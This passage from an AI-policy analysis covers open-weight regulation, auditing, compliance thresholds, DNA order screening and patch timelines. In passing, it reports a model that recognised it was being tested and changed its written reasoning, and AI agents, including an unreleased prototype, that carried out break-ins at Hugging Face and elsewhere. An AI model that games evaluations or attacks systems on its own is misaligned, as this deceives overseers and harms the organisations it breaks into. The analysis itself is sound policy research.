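| Betley and colleagues, insecure code | Further training | Yes, and for GPT-4o it was |
| Soligo and colleagues, the cause of the bad answers | Reading and changing internal activity | Only with unusually deep access |
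| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered training data | Training new models from scratch | No, unless a developer had handed over its training process |
| Wallace and colleagues, worst-case gpt-oss | Further training of an unreleased model | Yes, and OpenAI did it before publishing the weights |

Controlled access can also mean secure offices, monitored laptops or protected hardware that hides the weights from the auditor and the tests from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and AISI have tried such hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

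The larger weakness is that the company decides who gets access, whereas anyone can study Qwen's open weights without permission. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers conducted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, and that they couldn't query the main model involved.

How much research a rule would block depends on which models it covers. The four models in the lie-detection study have between 24 and 72 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion. A release limit that covered only models near the frontier would not have affected the study, but a ban on all open weights would have prevented it.

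But some problems may appear only in stronger models. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that OpenAI was testing it and changed its written reasoning to suit the study. Independent researchers can't look inside Astra to find out why. At the current lag between closed and open models, they might be able to examine an open model of similar ability within a year, but a limit on open models near the frontier would prevent that.

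### Do safety rules protect the companies that propose them?

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the leading companies form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of the companies' worries are sincere, but he also thinks they are spending huge sums without much protection from cheaper competitors. Kristy Loke finds it suspicious that the companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese open models began to undercut them.

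The timing is weak evidence, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came to light in the same few months. The companies' proposals are better evidence, and they differ between rules based on size and rules on open weights.

Rules based on size mainly bind the companies that support them. Anthropic's framework, for example, would cover Anthropic and leave out start-ups. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois law while industry trade groups opposed it. That law makes OpenAI pay for an audit and exempts smaller rivals, so it would be a poor way to burden them. But a few million dollars a year is a small cost for a company of OpenAI's size, so its support is only modest evidence of sincerity.

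Limits on open weights fit the charge better. Tom's Hardware says OpenAI reportedly backs a push in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Anthropic supports chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory tests before release. All these measures could slow the Chinese publishers that are taking customers from both companies. A test with a pass mark would also be harder for an open model, for the reasons given earlier. But OpenAI publishes some weights itself, and Anthropic opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, the restriction that would have helped its sales most directly.

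The companies' critics also have interests. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI start-ups, also opposed the bill.

The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competition. Yandle argued that such laws last because they serve both groups. The moral argument for a law can still be right, but the alliance is a good reason not to let the group that profits write the details.

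For open weights, that would mean a public body setting the tests and the pass mark. Governments could also pay to test models from publishers too small to afford it. If 20 near-frontier open models a year each needed a $450,000 basic audit, the total would be $9 million a year. A company that supported mandatory testing but opposed this funding would be much easier to accuse of self-interest.

### Moving below the threshold or abroad

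Rules that bind only large developers give others a reason to stay small. Evidence from AI is thin because the American laws are new, but the effect is clear in other industries. French companies take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano and colleagues found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. After the United States tightened its rules on financial controls, companies could delay some of the duties while their publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Feng Gao and colleagues found that companies near that limit invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to stay under it.

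A frontier developer would lose far more by staying small than a French manufacturer does, because it would give up billions in revenue to save a few million in compliance costs. Companies just behind the frontier should therefore be the main ones to limit their size, and they could also avoid the rules by stopping training just below a compute threshold.

Work done by contractors is a more worrying gap. The FRONTIER Act counts a company's affiliates, but an independent start-up that runs risky experiments for a large developer isn't an affiliate. The large developer could get the results while the start-up had only basic duties, or none if it never trained a frontier model. Lawmakers could close this gap by making large developers responsible for the work they commission.

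Whether rules would push developers abroad is harder to judge. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, warned that companies' research labs might leave New York because of the RAISE Act, but the group had a stake in the outcome. The version of the bill that lawmakers passed in 2025 also covered models that developers deployed in New York, so moving a lab out of the state wouldn't have been enough to avoid it.

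Businesses sometimes move in response to regulation. Rema Hanna found that stricter American air-pollution rules led affected multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. But cleaning up a factory can cost a noticeable share of the value of its output, while the paperwork in the example above costs 0.0075% of revenue.

Delay is a much stronger reason to move than compliance costs. Suppose the Commerce Secretary used the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model for 90 days, and that model brought in a quarter of the company's $10 billion annual revenue. The company would lose about $616 million, some 800 times what it spends on compliance. Such powers might be worth having, but they are the part of a narrow rule most likely to affect where companies train and release models.

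Companies can also withhold a product from a market without moving their staff. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mostly about privacy law, so it shows how a company may respond to uncertain rules, but not how companies would respond to frontier safety rules.

### Who remains when everyone is bound

The closest precedent for a rule that binds nearly everyone is probably the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside services, such as advertising and traffic measurement, for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

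Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left probably had few users, so the fall in new apps is more worrying. A rule that stopped hobbyists and start-ups from publishing models might likewise block many that few people would have used, along with a few that would have become important.

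The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that detailed disclosure rules and differing state laws hurt small companies most and entrench large ones. Cato gives no figures, but the GDPR evidence supports the general point. The argument applies less well to the current state laws, which exempt small companies from their heaviest duties and are becoming more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its definition of a large developer with California's $500 million test.

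If only a handful of companies could lawfully offer capable models, they would influence prices and also decide which questions the models answer and which countries can use them. Open weights spread that power, but less than you would expect from the number of models, because many are built on the same few. Those 170,000 derivatives, for example, are all based on Alibaba's models. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open base models, they can inherit the same flaw.

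Narrow rules would also leave auditors with very few clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that in other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its income from each one and could lose that income by giving a developer a failing audit. Illinois and New York already collect money from large developers to run their regimes, so a state could choose the auditors itself and pay them from the same fund.

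## Protecting the targets of misuse

The rules discussed so far try to control who has a capable model or what people do with it. If an equally capable model will be free to download within months, a government can also use those months to protect whatever people might attack with it. A hospital that has patched its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that protecting the targets of misuse is a better answer than trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation for good. She points out that a new ability is expensive only at first, so a rule meant to deny everyone a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium,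 until inspectors have to watch anyone with a plot of land because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. The buffer can start earlier if tests show clearly that the capability is coming, so better forecasts can lengthen it. Developers can also lengthen it by keeping their newest models closed for a while, which delays wide availability. Toner supports both measures, so her position is compatible with modest limits on publishing weights.

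### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible preparations by when they take effect in a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Rules on training and release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, given that the capability exists and has spread.

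The cyber examples below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The biology column applies their scheme to measures that other biosecurity proposals recommend.

| Type | Aim | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make the dangerous use harder or riskier for the attacker | Detect intruders early and prosecute them across borders | Refuse dangerous DNA orders |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing the first harm | Find and fix software flaws | Stockpile protective equipment and develop broad vaccines |
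| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Prepare hospitals and scale up treatments quickly |

Many of these measures would be worth having even without AI. Backup power helps in a storm, and a stockpile of masks helps against a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if the predicted attack never comes.

### Screening DNA orders

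Biology has a bottleneck that AI lacks. Anyone building a virus from a published genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports an assessment of more than 200 other points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising as screening DNA orders.

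About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade, but other companies screen badly or not at all. Software for checking sequences is free. Checking customers costs money, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Companies still save money by skipping the checks, and they see little danger in doing so because nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

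The United States made screening compulsory for some buyers of synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. These researchers must also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the laboratory, from certified suppliers. The machines must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't cleared. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

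The policy leaves several gaps:

- **Private buyers:** companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money can buy from anyone.
- **Short sequences:** pieces below 50 nucleotides escape the check. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for a biosecurity funder that new assembly methods make gene-length screening insufficient on its own.
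- **Older machines:** 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy covers only new synthesisers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require it.
- **Money:** the standards agency NIST has to test the screening programs and suppliers, but it has no guaranteed funding for the work.

A simple calculation shows why coverage matters. If 80% of suppliers screen, each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker picks one supplier at random, the chance of catching the order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If only 20% of suppliers screen, it is 18%. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, it is zero in both cases. In IFP's more detailed model, which includes repeated attempts, going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves little, but results improve rapidly above 50–60%. IFP therefore wants 80% coverage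 and enough secrecy that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen.

The new policy works against that secrecy because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so an attacker can probably find out too and buy from one that isn't. A law covering every supplier would largely solve this within the United States. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, along with audits and tests using disguised orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers of a June letter calling for such a law. The law would demand little of them, since DNA companies would do the screening, but leaders of American DNA companies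 signed the letter as well.

Attackers could still order from abroad, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns. New Zealand has a screening bill, the EU has included screening in its Biotech Act, and the UK has made it a priority. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread the practice without a treaty. One piece of evidence is a German supplier IFP spoke to, which adopted better screening software for customers who wanted to qualify for US grants.

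The biggest problem may be that open models are advancing faster than policy. ChatGPT Agent reached OpenAI's High level for biology in July 2025. If open models followed four to seven months later, they reached that level by February 2026, at least 20 months before the American policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Companies can move much faster than Congress. When researchers found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software, the software's makers shipped fixes before the study appeared in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Those companies already had customers and working products to update. Congress still hasn't passed a law requiring anyone to use screening software.

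### Early access for defenders

In cybersecurity, where the same model can help attackers and defenders, a developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Instead of releasing the model generally, it offered access to large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software through Project Glasswing. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 worked similarly.

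Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release, and want governments to encourage companies to build defensive AI. They cite a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as an early example. At the competition's final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 without human help.

Early access to a model does most to protect software whose owner can find and fix its flaws. A small water company probably won't be invited to test an unreleased model, but it benefits if the firm that makes its control software is invited, as long as the company installs the repaired version.

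### How long fixes take

Recent measurements suggest that many organisations take months to do so.

| Measurement | Days |
|---|---|
| Average time attackers took to exploit a flaw in 2025 (Mandiant) | 7 |
| Median time to finish installing fixes (Verizon) | 43 |
| Median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Moody's) | 87 |
| Median time to fix other flaws (Moody's) | 107 |
| Capability lag of four to seven months | about 120 to 210 |

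The Mandiant figure, down from 63 days in 2018, comes from Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026). The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* gives Verizon's figure, which rose from 32 days. The other two are from Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Verizon and Moody's used different data, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that patching slowed. The rise within Verizon's own data is more worrying.

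Even a four-month capability lag is longer than the 107 days it takes half of organisations to apply a fix, but defenders also need time to find the flaw and write the fix. If that takes 60 days after they get early access, half of organisations would have the fix by day 167. That is about six weeks before attackers can download an equally capable model if the lag is seven months, but about six weeks after if it is four months. In either case, the other half would still be exposed on day 167.

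Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can work backwards from it to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, without waiting for an open model to match the frontier. An organisation that takes 107 days to install a fix is vulnerable for about 100 days after the average attacker is ready. Early access for defenders could therefore make slow organisations less safe for a while, by producing more fixes than they can install.

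According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google found that newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers study the fixes. They can't tell from these figures how much of the growth AI caused.

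Finding more security flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to act on them. In a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees said they closed or postponed reports of flaws without fully checking them. ProjectDiscovery sells tools for this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise it. Automatic updates, and services that the supplier fixes centrally, seem more promising than asking every customer to work faster.

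### Why defenders need to hear from large developers

Defenders can prepare for a capability only if somebody tells them about it, and the first people to know are usually inside a large developer. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, releases it as a closed service in April, and an open model matches it in September. Defenders have eight months to prepare before the open model arrives if the developer shares its test results in January, but five if they learn about the capability when the closed service is released.

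This makes narrow rules for large developers more useful to people who think capability will spread anyway. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to report large training runs, dangerous-capability tests, how people use their models, and incidents. The American laws and bills already require some of this, including incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. The summaries could help most with preparation because they can come before a model is released, but hospitals and software companies will gain little if officials don't share the warnings.

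The arrangement also relies on closed developers reaching new capabilities first. If a publisher below the legal thresholds reached one first and released the weights immediately, there would be no buffer.

### Attacks that defences may not stop

Some attacks may cost far less than any defence against them. IFP says synthesising the genetic material for poliovirus cost researchers $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost less than $1,000, while vaccines for a new disease have to reach billions of people. ChinaTalk says a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds a gap.

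Governments can make a biological attack harder as well as treat its victims. DNA screening, for example, is fairly cheap, and a British estimate that IFP cites puts its benefit at £3.50 for every £1 spent. But the estimate depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well, and screening doesn't help once a pathogen is spreading.

For cyberattacks, the evidence so far favours defenders slightly more. Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who thinks AI currently helps people find flaws more than exploit them. These percentages are less comforting than they look because they count only attacks that somebody noticed, and because Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker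 run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others.

Defences also tend to reach poor institutions last. Public bodies repaired only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days, the lowest share of any sector, according to data from the security company Detectify (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine. When a town uses an online email service, the provider can fix flaws centrally, so the town doesn't have to install updates. But this doesn't help a hospital whose scanner runs on software its maker no longer supports. Someone has to pay for a replacement, and a warning from a frontier developer doesn't provide the money.

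Toner accepts that very fast progress could overwhelm her strategy, particularly if several threats arrive at once. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

She also excludes loss of control from the argument. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the target faced the capability before the public knew it existed. Ordinary security still helps in such cases. Stronger passwords might have stopped some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and removing exposed credentials would have made the Hugging Face attack harder. But the targets had no time to prepare for those particular agents, and only the developers could have prevented the agents from attacking in the first place.
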